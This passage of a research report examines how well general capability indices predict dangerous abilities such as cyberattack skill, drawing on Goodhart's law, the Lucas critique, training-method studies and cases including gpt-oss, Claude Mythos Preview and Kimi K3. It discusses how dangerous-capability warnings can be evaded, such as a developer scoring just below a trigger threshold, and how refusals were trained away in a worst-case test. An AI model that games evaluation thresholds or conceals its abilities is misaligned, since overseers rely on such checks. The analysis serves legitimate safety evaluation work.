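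Sha and Zhao also calculated an effective number of independent dimensions, which is 1 when all tests rank the models alike and would be 6 if the leaderboard's six tests varied independently. It was 2.65 among the weakest models, 1.40 among the upper-middle ones and 2.52 among the strongest. They suspect that developers trained the strongest models in more varied ways. They ruled out unequal score spreads as the cause by rescaling each benchmark within each group. But rescaling doesn't undo range restriction, which could still account for part of the difference.

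### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes" (quoted in *Embedded Agency*, 2019). *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways a measure can diverge from the goal it stands for. In a warning system, the measure is the index, and it stands for the dangerous ability the tester wants to know about.

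The regressional variant comes from imperfect correlation. Selecting cases with a high measure also selects for favorable noise, as happens when a coach chooses basketball players by height alone. The line in the worked example accounts for this because it predicts a hazard score of 1.8 at G = 2, rather than 2.

In the extremal variant, the measure moves outside the range in which the relationship was observed. The developer in the first section took this risk by fitting a line to models with an index between 20 and 60 and extending it to 85. The line may have been too simple all along, or a different process may operate at higher values.

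The causal variant, in which somebody's action changes the relationship itself, is closest to specialized training. For example, a company might use a model of wind speeds to place windmills, then build so many that they slow the wind. Manheim and Garrabrant emphasize that this can happen even if everyone understood the original relationship perfectly.

They give two school examples. In the first, a teacher alters grades, which changes the measure but not the learning, like a developer whose training raises a score without improving the ability. In the second, students take two tests with correlated scores, and the teacher trains them in general test-taking skills. Those skills then explain less of the difference between students' scores, so the correlation probably falls, although no student has become worse at anything. This is much like range restriction, except that the teacher caused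 it.

In the adversarial variant, someone with different aims exploits the rule. If a score of 70 on an index triggers an expensive test, a developer has a reason to build models that score 69 and put the remaining effort into skills the index doesn't measure.

A warning can fail even when nobody is trying to beat it. Most examples of Goodhart's law involve someone who wants to raise the measure. But a developer who trains a model on security work because customers will pay for it can break the correlation without ever having thought about the index.

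### The Lucas critique

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas made a similar argument about government policy in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*. The large economic models of the time forecast the next few quarters well, and economists also used them to predict the effects of untried policies. Lucas accepted the short-term forecasts but rejected these predictions, because the models' coefficients came from people's decisions, and people decide differently when policy changes. A model's accurate forecasts under the old policy were therefore no evidence that it could predict the effects of a new one.

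His best-known example concerns the apparent trade-off between inflation and output. In his model, sellers see the price of their own product but have to guess how much of any rise is general inflation. They produce more when prices rise faster than they expected:

output = trend + slope × (actual inflation − expected inflation)

While average inflation is steady, expected inflation is constant, and an economist will find a stable gain in output for every extra point of inflation. If the government then raises inflation permanently, expectations rise by the same amount and the gain disappears. The intercept of the relationship between inflation and output has moved, as it does when specialized training shifts a specific ability. Policy can also change the slope. If it makes the general price level more erratic, sellers attribute more of each price rise to inflation and respond less, which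 corresponds to a changed loading.

Lucas also explained how forecasters stayed accurate with models that were wrong in this way. When a model's errors ran in one direction for a while, forecasters adjusted its intercept. Testers can likewise refit their line whenever new hazard scores arrive. This works if recipes change slowly, but the new fit comes too late for the first model with a very different recipe. Lucas's example of a sudden change was a temporary income tax surcharge. As soon as a government announces one, people start spending a larger share of their remaining income.

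The comparison with economics is weak in one respect because Lucas's argument depends on people who look ahead, and benchmark scores involve no expectations. *The Importance of Social and Government Learning in Ex Ante Policy Evaluation* (2019) partly answers this objection by arguing that unstable coefficients can affect any statistical model of an economy and need not come from expectations. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, presents the critique as a warning that acting on a pattern may destroy the evidence for it. AI testers need only this broader version, because the line's coefficients depend on the training recipe, and the reason doesn't matter for their purposes.

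*Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) cites later work by Leeper and Zha, and by Sims and Zha, who argued that a modest change in policy can leave the old relationships usable because the public takes a long time to notice it. Training has no such delay, because the model changes as soon as the data do. A slightly different recipe may still produce only a slightly different residual, but a developer would have to measure which changes count as slight. The amount of extra training is a poor guide, since brief training on one kind of task could raise a hazard score more than long general training.

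### Tails, saturated tests and thresholds

The probabilities in the worked example assume that the residual follows a normal distribution, under which very large residuals almost never occur. A few intensively specialized models in the pool would make them more common. If the residual instead follows a heavier-tailed Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, scaled to the same standard deviation, the chance of exceeding the threshold at G = 1 rises from 0.6% to 1.1%. At G = 0, where models look safest, it rises from about 2 in a million to about 2 in a thousand, so the normal distribution underestimates the chance by a much larger factor there.

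El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved a related result. When people optimize a measure too far, whether this is merely useless or harms the goal depends on the tails of the distribution of the gap between the measure and the goal.

Saturated tests cause a different error. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) defines saturation as a benchmark's loss of power to distinguish between the relevant models, which often happens near the maximum score. If the exams behind the index saturate, G stops rising while general ability continues to improve. Hazard scores then rise above the line, and a tester may suspect specialized training where there was none. If the hazard test saturates first, a real jump in the ability it measures barely changes the score.

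Saturation can also make models look more alike than they are. Sha and Zhao followed 134 coding agents on SWE-bench Verified while the average share of solved tasks rose from 25% to 66%. The effective number of dimensions fell by 28%. The decline vanished when they repeated the analysis with the 70 tasks on which the spread of results had hardly changed.

The straight line poorly describes activities with several necessary steps. Suppose a task has ten independent steps, and a model has a 90% chance of succeeding at each of the first nine and a 10% chance at the last. It completes the whole task about 4% of the time. Training that raises only the last step to 90% increases this to about 35%. In a model that succeeds at each of the other nine steps only half the time, the same training would raise overall success from 0.02% to less than 0.2%. "+1 to H" is too simple here because the effect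 of specialized training depends on what else the model can do.

Some formal work on testing assumes that the correlation between capabilities holds. In *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) model a tester who wants to know how dangerous an AI system is. They place all dangers on one scale of severity and assume that a system fails every test above its own level. As tentative support, they cite the view of testers and safety researchers that more severe abilities are harder to achieve. The assumption is plausible for models that improve evenly, but specialized training could produce a model that passes a severe test and fails a milder one. A tester who starts with the mildest test and stops at the first failure would then miss the more severe ability.

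## Reinforcement learning and fine-tuning on one domain

The worked example in the last section assumed that training could add 1 to a model's hazard score without changing its index. In a real model, skills share many parameters, so training on one kind of task can also improve or damage other skills. The effect depends a good deal on the training method and on whose answers the model learns from.

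### The two objectives

In supervised fine-tuning, the developer collects questions with example answers and makes those answers more probable. The computer minimizes this loss:

fine-tuning loss = −(average of log π(y | x))

Here x is a question, y is the example answer, and π(y | x) is the model's probability of giving that answer. The loss is large when the model gives the examples low probability, so training changes the model most where the examples differ from what it would have written. The examples usually come from people or a stronger model.

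Reinforcement learning on checkable rewards needs only a way to check answers. A common version has four steps:

1. The model writes several answers to the same question.
2. A program gives each answer a reward, such as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The computer subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and usually divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage.
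4. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative advantage less probable.

If 4 of 16 answers are right, the average reward is 0.25. Before the division, each right answer has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.25. If all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Reinforcement learning therefore mostly strengthens skills the model already shows sometimes, while fine-tuning can also teach it answers it would almost never have given.

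Many developers add a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

objective = average reward − β × KL(trained model, starting model)

The KL divergence measures how differently two models spread their probability over the possible answers. It is 0 when they agree exactly, and β sets how strongly training penalizes divergence. In *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) used a β of 0.02 and five answers per question to train a small security model for Cisco.

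Suppose a question can be solved correctly by two methods. In theory, the best possible model under this objective multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(reward/β) and rescales the results to add up to 100%. With β = 0.02, a reward of 1 multiplies the probability by e^50, so the wrong answers practically disappear. The last column shows a model fine-tuned only on examples that use method B.

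| | Starting model | Reinforcement learning | Fine-tuning on method B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, method A | 30% | 75% | 0% |
| Correct, method B | 10% | 25% | 100% |
| Wrong | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| KL divergence from the start | 0 | 0.92 | 2.30 |

Both trained models always answer correctly, but the fine-tuned one has moved much further from the original model. Reinforcement learning raises the average reward by 0.6 here, while the penalty is only 0.02 × 0.92, or about 0.02. A penalty this small hardly slows the learning of correct answers. It mainly discourages changes that don't raise the reward, such as abandoning method A.

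### Spillover and forgetting

Neither objective has a term for skills outside the training questions. The drift penalty doesn't cover those skills either, because it is calculated only on answers to the training questions. A model could stay close to its starting point in mathematics and still change how it answers in Hindi.

Training a model on one skill can improve another that uses some of the same steps. Practice at long calculations might teach a model to check intermediate results, which would also help with programming. Some improvements are more superficial, as when a model learns to put its final answer where a grading program looks for it. The other skill may stay the same if the training requires only small adjustments to the model. It can get worse if training changes shared parameters in ways that help the trained skill but harm the other, which researchers call forgetting.

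Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared how much reinforcement learning and fine-tuning make a model forget. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model many times, with different settings, on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools, then tested each version on six unrelated benchmarks. Reinforcement learning improved the new skill while the benchmark scores stayed nearly constant, even without the drift penalty. Fine-tuning reached similar scores on the new task only with substantial losses on the benchmarks, and the losses were worst after mathematics training.

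How far a model moved on the new task, measured by KL divergence, predicted how much it forgot. A simple curve accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting in the language models. The researchers also tested a much smaller network, already trained to recognize clothing, that sorted pictures of digits into even and odd. For that network, the curve accounted for 96% of the variation, while measures of how much the parameters had changed accounted for only 34% to 58%.

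In the small test case, Shenfeld and colleagues could also work out which correct labels were closest to what the network would already have answered. Fine-tuning on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. So the objective seems to matter mainly because it determines where the training answers come from. In reinforcement learning they come from the model itself, and the researchers proved for a simplified setting that, of the solutions that always earn the reward, this leads to the one closest to the original model. They don't know why moving further from the original model on one task damages performance on others, or whether this relationship holds in the largest models.

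### Two ways of training on the same mathematics questions

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained two copies of a 14-billion-parameter model on the same mathematics questions. They trained one copy on a larger model's worked solutions and the other with reinforcement learning that used only the correct final answers. The table gives average scores on three groups of four benchmarks each. The second group covers science, programming, planning and medicine, and the third covers tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions.

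| | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Little reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 27.7 | 30.2 | 45.7 |
| After fine-tuning | 49.8 | 45.3 | 21.1 |
| After reinforcement learning | 53.8 | 51.0 | 53.2 |

(The paper prints 60.0 instead of 51.0, but the four scores behind it average 51.0.)

After fine-tuning, the model's mathematics score rises by 22 points, but its average on the eight tests outside mathematics falls from 37.9 to 33.2. Someone who looked only at those eight tests would conclude that the model had become slightly weaker. After reinforcement learning, both the mathematics score and the average on the other tests rise, the latter to 52.1. If the trained skill were dangerous, someone relying on the eight tests would be more likely to miss it in the fine-tuned model.

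Some of these changes probably reflect how the models answered more than what they could do. The starting model had not yet learned to follow instructions. Its score on the planning test rose from 10.7 to more than 65 with either method, and mathematics practice is unlikely to have improved planning that much. Fine-tuning cut the score on a test of spotting false statements from 35.7 to 2.3, which looks more like a failure to answer in the expected form than a loss of knowledge. The comparison between methods is more convincing because both copies started from the same model. Huan and colleagues found the same pattern in more than 20 public models, although those models differ in many other ways.

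The legal and medical models in *CapTrack* are consistent with this. Under matched training conditions, fine-tuning on instructions reduced the measured abilities by 12.7% on average, compared with 2.7% for direct preference optimization, in which a model learns from pairs of answers with the better one marked. Reinforcement learning, which Thede and colleagues tried on fewer models, caused a similarly small reduction on average.

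Replacing the legal data with a general collection of the same size brought no consistent benefit, so narrow subject matter alone doesn't explain the damage. Limiting how far fine-tuning could change the model reduced the damage, but it also reduced the gain in legal skill. This trade-off may be specific to fine-tuning, because Shenfeld and colleagues found almost no loss when reinforcement learning reached the same level of new skill.

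### Specialists that improve at one thing

The clearest example of a gain that stays in one domain comes from a very small model. *KALAVAI* (Kumaresan, 2026) gave three copies of a 410-million-parameter model the same amount of further training in ordinary next-word prediction, one on computer code, one on science and one on fiction. The table shows the change in each copy's prediction error, so negative numbers are improvements.

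| Trained on | Error on code | Error on science | Error on fiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | −10.0% | +0.6% | +0.1% |
| Science | +4.1% | −11.6% | +2.9% |
| Fiction | +0.7% | −0.1% | −25.4% |

The code and fiction specialists each changed a lot in one ability and hardly at all in the others, much like the shift in the last section's worked example. The science specialist got noticeably worse at the other two subjects. A fourth copy, trained on a mixture of all three subjects for as long as the three specialists combined, improved at all of them. A developer who made only mixed models would see the three abilities always improve together and might wrongly conclude that they can't improve separately.

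These are errors in predicting text, though, and the starting model had completed only 7% of its original training. Testing a fully trained model on useful work is stricter. Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*, examined seven public models that other developers had trained to fix reported bugs, the task in SWE-bench Verified. These models scored 13 to 33 percentage points higher on that benchmark than the models they started from.

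The researchers then gave all the models three other kinds of task from Django, the software project that supplies 46% of SWE-bench Verified's problems. The models had to write a missing piece of code, complete a half-written one, or repair a broken one. A fourth test consisted of self-contained programming puzzles. If the training had improved coding in general, gains should have been easy to see on the Django tasks. But 18 of the 28 comparisons with the starting models showed declines, and the median change was −2.4 points.

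Two of the seven models account for the five largest declines, and both sometimes did not follow the required output format. Among the other five models, 11 scores fell and 9 rose, about what we would expect if the training had no effect on the other tasks. The researchers ran each test only once, so the small changes mean little. Only DeepSWE-Preview, whose developers used reinforcement learning, improved on most of the four tests. That fits the comparisons above, but it is just one model.

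Shibaev and colleagues also fine-tuned two models on each Django task separately. All six resulting models improved on the task they were trained on, by 5 to 23 points, but 13 of their 18 other scores declined. Fine-tuning can therefore improve one coding skill while weakening a closely related one, so a high score on one popular coding benchmark is weak evidence about another skill if the developer has trained for that benchmark.

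### A mathematics gain that was mostly formatting

Reinforcement learning can weaken skills it doesn't target. In *Outside the Purview of the Reward*, Raj, Malik and colleagues (2026) studied a model for English and eight Indian languages. They used reinforcement learning to train two branches from the same fine-tuned version. They trained the first, which they released publicly, on mathematics, multiple-choice questions, structured output and office tasks with software tools. The second branch's training also included following instructions in Indian languages, with an extra reward for answering in the right script.

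| | Start | Released branch | Second branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 48.7 | 84.8 | 86.8 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 72.9 | 74.4 | 65.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 51.4 | 61.3 | 48.2 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 66.7 | 77.3 | 63.3 |
| XQuAD, Indian languages (reading) | 36.5 | 17.2 | 50.4 |

In XQuAD, a model must find the answer to a question in a passage of text. Its F1 score measures how well the words of the model's answer match those of the correct one, on a scale from 0 to 100. The released branch gained 36.07 points on MATH but lost 19.32 on the Indian-language version of XQuAD. It gained 11.71 on the English version, which has the same rules, and it also improved on translation and several knowledge tests in Indian languages. The loss was therefore not part of a general decline in either reading comprehension or Indian languages.

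The starting model solved 73% of the AIME problems but only 49% of the MATH problems, which are generally much easier. This suggests that something was wrong with the MATH result. MATH requires the final answer in a box, and the model used one only 55.2% of the time before training, compared with 91.6% afterwards. Its boxed answers were right in 91.1% of cases before training and 92.6% afterwards. Raj and colleagues calculate that 95% of the gain was associated with the increase in boxed answers. They didn't regrade the unboxed answers, so some of those may also have been wrong, but the model's AIME score rose by only 1.5 points, which suggests that its mathematics had not improved much.

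The loss in reading may also be partly a change in behavior. By one measurement, the share of XQuAD answers in English rose from 8.7% to 91.7%, although such measurements varied between test runs. None of the released branch's rewards depended on the language of the answer, and in groups that mixed scripts, answers in the Latin alphabet received somewhat more reward. Grading wordy answers more leniently barely raised the score.

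The second branch recovered the reading score and kept the gain on MATH, but it did worse than the released branch in programming, general knowledge and competition mathematics. A general capability index that simply averaged all the tests would rate the two branches almost the same, although they differ by 33 points on one test and by 13 or 14 in the opposite direction on others. The main comparisons involve a single training run per branch. The second recipe also changed many things at once, so it's unclear which change caused which difference.

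Raj and colleagues also describe an easy mistake to make in such studies. They first compared the released branch with the wrong version of the starting model, which made the AIME gain look like 40 points instead of 1.5. Most other scores looked normal, and they found the error only by checking the file records.

### Training on security exercises

Security exercises suit both reinforcement learning and fine-tuning. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the model has to find a hidden piece of text in a deliberately vulnerable system, and a program can immediately check whether it has succeeded. *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025) used just 486 successful attempts by two stronger models to fine-tune models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. *Cyber-Zero* (2025) used 9,464 recordings. In *Improving LLM Agents with Reinforcement Learning on Cryptographic CTF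 Challenges* (2025), a program generated new exercises from 50 families of algorithms, so developers need not run out of them.

This general kind of fine-tuning raises security scores. The models in *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models* (2025), which have 4 to 20 billion parameters, scored 7% to 14% higher on average than baseline models from the same families. But this is evidence of decoupling only if their general scores didn't rise as much.

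Yang and colleagues tested Cisco's 8-billion-parameter security model on ten security benchmarks and ten general ones, so its performance in the two areas can be compared. The model was trained first on 8 billion tokens of security text, then on about two million examples, and finally with reinforcement learning.

The model scored 69.1% on a multiple-choice exam about security threats, almost the same as the 69.2% scored by a 70-billion-parameter general model from the same family. On a test of matching known software flaws to the right category, it scored 75.3%, higher than every other model in the comparison, including OpenAI's GPT-5 family. On most of the general benchmarks, it did about as well as an ordinary model of its size. A tester who relied on those general scores would therefore greatly underestimate its security knowledge.

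These tests measure knowledge that defenders need as much as attackers do, and none requires the model to break into anything, so they are correlated indicators at best. The training mix may explain why the general scores held up. Only a little over a quarter of the examples concerned security, and about a third were mathematics and programming problems. Developers include general material because they want a specialist that can still hold a conversation and write code.

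### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and change, its researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with expert staff and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. They used OpenAI's own reinforcement learning methods to train the larger version of the model, which has 120 billion parameters, on biology in one run and cybersecurity in another.

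Scores rose substantially on many biology tests, most of all on a set of written questions about biological threats. The release version scored 0 on these questions because it refused to answer, while the trained version scored above the researchers' estimate of about 20% for human experts. The researchers attribute most of the biology improvement to the removal of refusals and to better use of a web browser. Even after training on material made for this task, the model remained below experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols.

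The researchers report that the extra training largely preserved the model's reasoning, and that training only to remove refusals could keep scores on benchmarks such as GPQA steady. Biology scores therefore rose without a comparable rise in general ability, and the residuals grew.

The result was different in cybersecurity, where training on 264 exercises improved the model's performance on professional-level ones slightly, but within the margin of error. Without hints, the trained model, the original version and OpenAI's o3 all failed every attempt at five simulated networks. The original had never refused these tasks, so training could not improve results by removing refusals. The browser didn't help either, because the trained model did not use it in 74% of attempts and found something useful in only 4%. Fine-tuning on a stronger model's successful attempts and letting the model choose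 among several possible next steps added no more than four percentage points.

Wallace and colleagues found that most failures had little to do with security. The model wasted time on slow commands, misused its tools or gave up too early on promising approaches. It had already been trained extensively in such general skills, so a little more practice on security couldn't fix these failures. Similarly, in the ten-step task in the last section, improving one step hardly mattered while the others stayed weak.

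This probably explains much of the difference from Cisco's model. Extra training can raise scores on a knowledge test without improving much else, but an attack on a network requires many general skills at once, and weaknesses in those skills kept the hazard score low. A stronger starting model would have fewer such weaknesses, so the same security training might have a much larger effect. OpenAI's result is also a lower limit on what an attacker could achieve, because the training set was small and contained no real, previously unknown flaws.

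### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous for general release because of its skill at cyberattacks. Anthropic attributes the improvement in this skill to better coding, reasoning and autonomy. If that is right, Mythos Preview is a counterexample to the pattern in Cisco's model, because its hazard score would have risen with its general abilities, not because of practice on attacks.

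Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of them tests of exploit development, into a separate cyber index. The index had been rising along a roughly straight line since early 2025, and Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of that line, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

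Some observers had thought Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 equally good at cyberattacks, partly because many early comparisons used benchmarks on which both were already close to the maximum score, and partly because some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5. The April version, which Anthropic gave to its partners, was much stronger. It completed Cooling Tower, one of AISI's simulated attacks, in 3 of 10 attempts, and no other model had ever completed it.

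The jump is also less certain for finding flaws than for exploiting them. Across 21 organizations, the number of publicly recorded serious flaws was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million worth of model use, so they were also searching much harder. In curl, a widely used program that other AI tools had already examined, Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw. A tester who treats "cyber ability" as one number would miss this difference between finding and exploiting flaws.

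Being 7 months ahead of the cyber trend is not the same as being ahead of what the general index predicts. Epoch AI compared the model with earlier cyber scores over time, whereas a residual depends on the model's own general ability. If both indexes rise steadily, the comparison is simple:

residual in months = lead on the cyber index − lead on the general index

The residual is Mythos Preview's lead over the cyber trend, estimated at 7 months, minus its lead over the general trend. If the general lead were also 7 months, the residual would be zero, and a warning based on the general index would have worked as intended. If the general lead were only 1 month, the residual would be about 6 months, and the warning might have come too late. If it were 5 months, the residual would be 2 months, which is too small to distinguish from zero when the cyber lead could be anything from 3 to 13 months.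 The cyber trend alone isn't enough to tell which case is closest to the truth.

Anthropic's explanation would not settle the question either, because intensive coding practice could improve exploit development by more than the general index predicts, even if nobody had trained the model on any security exercises. The index covers many subjects besides programming, and Epoch AI's earlier analysis found that Claude models were unusually strong at agentic work for their overall level.

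## Distillation from a stronger model

Huan and colleagues used distillation when they fine-tuned a model on a larger model's worked solutions. A student model trained this way can have a different mix of strengths from its teacher, depending on the training method, the questions the developer asks the teacher, and the student's size.

### Learning from probabilities and learning from text

When a language model writes, it gives every possible next token a probability and then picks one. A developer with full access to the teacher can train the student to match all of these probabilities:

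loss on probabilities = −(average over positions of the sum of p(teacher) × log p(student))

The sum covers every token that could come next. Suppose the teacher gives three tokens probabilities of 80%, 15% and 5%, and the student gives them 50%, 25% and 25%. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.83. The lowest possible loss is 0.61, which the student reaches when its probabilities equal the teacher's. The difference of 0.22 is the KL divergence between the two distributions.

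Companies that sell access to a model usually return only its text. An outsider can then use the ordinary fine-tuning loss, with the teacher's answers as the examples:

loss on text = −(average of log p(student) for the token that the teacher picked)

In the same example, the loss is 0.69 when the teacher picks the first token and 1.39 when it picks either of the others. The teacher picks the first one 80% of the time, so the average is again 0.83. With enough text, both losses lead to the same student. But a single sampled token doesn't show whether the teacher's probabilities were concentrated on one token or spread almost evenly, so learning from text takes more examples.

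In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answers and the teacher scores each token using its own probabilities, so the student learns from its own mistakes. Developers mostly do this with teachers they own. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a Korean model that its developer made by training twelve specialist models and distilling them into one. On a test of Korean office work, the model scored 86.8, up from its predecessor's 3.4, and roughly equaled a model more than six times its size. The developer had also changed the architecture and the agent training, so distillation may account for only part of the gain.

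### The questions behind the data

Both losses are averages over the answers that the developer collects. A subject's weight in the average is therefore its share of those answers:

weight of a subject = questions asked × share answered / total answers collected

Suppose a developer asks a teacher a million questions: 600,000 about coding, 390,000 about general knowledge and 10,000 about exploit development. The teacher answers 99% of the first two kinds, but a safety filter lets through only 5% of the third. The developer collects 980,600 answers, of which 500 are about exploit development. That is about 1 in 2,000, compared with about 1 in 100 without the filter. The student would probably turn out much the same if the developer had never asked about exploits.

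The other 9,500 responses are refusals, which teach the student to refuse unless the developer removes them from the data. Some services instead pass blocked questions to a weaker model, so the student learns from the weaker model's answers.

The student may still have some ability in a subject given no weight in the distillation data, from pretraining or because training on code carries over to it. Knowledge that doesn't appear in the teacher's outputs is harder to transfer, which is why some researchers use distillation to make unlearning last.

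### Imitation models and small reasoning models

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, fine-tuned open models with up to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters judged about 70% of these models' outputs to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of factual knowledge, coding and problem solving, fine-tuning closed little of the gap between the open models and ChatGPT, except on tasks that were common in the training data. The models learned ChatGPT's confident, well-organized style much better than its abilities. Training on answers to questions like those in one factual test did raise the score on that test.

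Two years later, distillation transferred a real skill. For *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek fine-tuned smaller models on about 800,000 examples, roughly three quarters of them reasoning problems with worked solutions from its R1 model. The table compares three of these smaller models with R1 and with GPT-4o, a much larger general model from OpenAI.

| | AIME 2024 (contest mathematics) | GPQA Diamond (science) |
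|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3 | 49.9 |
| Student, 1.5 billion parameters | 28.9 | 33.8 |
| Student, 7 billion | 55.5 | 49.1 |
| Student, 32 billion | 72.6 | 62.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 79.8 | 71.5 |

The smallest student solved three times as many contest problems as GPT-4o but scored far below it on the science exam, where guessing earns 25%. This is probably because a small model has room for the methods of contest mathematics but not for a large store of facts. Distillation doesn't fully explain the contest results, because the two smaller students started from models already specialized in mathematics. Still, anyone who used contest mathematics as an indicator of scientific knowledge would have ranked the smallest student above GPT-4o.

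### Kimi K3 on security tests

Kimi K3 is a more recent and more disputed case. The Beijing company Moonshot AI released it on July 16, 2026, and published its weights soon afterwards. Distillation was certainly part of its training. According to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, Moonshot trained nine teacher models of its own, for general, agentic and coding work at three levels of reasoning effort, and distilled them into the final model. The dispute is about whether Moonshot also used outputs from Anthropic's Claude.

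A week after the release, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published a joint assessment of the model's cyber skills (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). They used two tests. The first, *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026), is built from 41 known flaws in the software that runs web page code in Chrome. It gives credit for up to 16 milestones per flaw, from reaching the faulty code to full code execution, where the attacker can run any code they choose. The second, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network.

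K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench. GLM-5.2, previously the most cyber-capable open model, scored 24%. The leading US models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. K3 did not achieve full code execution on any of the 41 tasks, while the most cyber-capable models achieved it on an average of 20.

In the simulated attack, K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the most cyber-capable US models reached 28.5. TechInformed points out that the later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge. The gap between 17 and 28.5 is therefore wider than it looks. K3 completed the whole attack in 1 of 10 attempts, and the two best models had done so in 6 and 7. If K3's true success rate were 60%, it would have only about a 1 in 600 chance of succeeding once or not at all in 10 attempts.

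### The same model on general tests

K3's general scores are close to those of the leading models. The first column below is each model's unweighted average on the 25 tests in Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, that have scores from 0 to 100 for all six models. The ExploitBench scores for the three older models come from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026).

| | Average of 25 general tests | DeepSWE (software) | ExploitBench |
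|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 59.9 | 70.0 | – |
| Kimi K3 | 59.1 | 67.5 | 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.5 | 73.0 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.4 | 59.0 | 38 |
| GPT-5.5 | 53.4 | 67.0 | 41 |
| GLM-5.2 | 49.4 | 46.2 | 21 |

K3 has a higher general average than Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 but a lower hazard score. A straight line fitted to the three older models predicts an ExploitBench score of about 53 for K3, so its residual is about −21. Three models are far too few for a reliable line, and K3 lies outside their range. GLM-5.2 also scored 3 points higher in the joint assessment than in CAISI's earlier one, so the two sets of results aren't exactly comparable. The residual is probably negative, but its size is very uncertain.

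K3's 44-point gap to the leading US models exaggerates the problem, because those models average 76.2%, well above even the 57.2% that CAISI measured for Claude Mythos Preview two weeks earlier. K3 trails Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 by only 6 to 9 points, or perhaps 12 after allowing for the difference between the two assessments.

Scoring zero on full code execution is also common among models below the very top, because a model must first succeed at every earlier stage. When Lee and Brumley tested nine models in May, Mythos Preview achieved full code execution on 18 of the 41 flaws. The eight publicly available models, including GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, achieved it on none in the main test, though GPT-5.5 achieved it once when it ran in OpenAI's own agent software.

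Among open models, the indicators give the same ranking. *Reasoning is topologically simple* (2026) lists Epoch Capabilities Index values of 157.4 for K3 and 151.8 for GLM-5.2, and K3 also did better on both security tests.

Moonshot chose the general tests and ran many of them itself. In its launch post, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), the company says that K3 trails both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall, yet the average above puts it ahead of Sol. The selection may therefore favor K3 somewhat. CAISI's tests of four other models show how much the choice of general test matters:

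| | GPQA Diamond (science) | PortBench (software, private) | ExploitBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 91.4 | 41.7 | 21.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 90.9 | 60.7 | 38.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 95.5 | 78.0 | 40.7 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 92.9 | 80.1 | 57.2 |

The science exam is nearly saturated and hardly distinguishes between models whose hazard scores range from 21 to 57. PortBench, in which a model rewrites programs in another language, ranks the four models in the same order as ExploitBench. CAISI keeps PortBench private, so developers can't train on its tasks. GLM-5.2's developer had placed its coding skill between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but the model scored significantly below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. If K3's public software scores also overstate its skill, an inflated index would account for part of its negative residual.

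### The filtered-teacher hypothesis

The Decoder suggests distillation as an explanation. If Moonshot trained K3 largely on Claude's answers about general knowledge, programming and agentic work, K3 could match Claude on ordinary benchmarks. But Anthropic's safety filters block advanced questions about cyberattacks, so the data would contain little about exploits, and K3 would not have learned that skill. The UK AISI / CAISI assessment doesn't mention distillation.

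The hypothesis depends on Moonshot having used a lot of Claude's output. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused Moonshot of collecting more than 3.4 million exchanges with Claude through fraudulent accounts. In July, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop K3. According to NDTV's *US Alleges China's Moonshot Used Anthropic To Build Powerful AI*, Moonshot had not responded.

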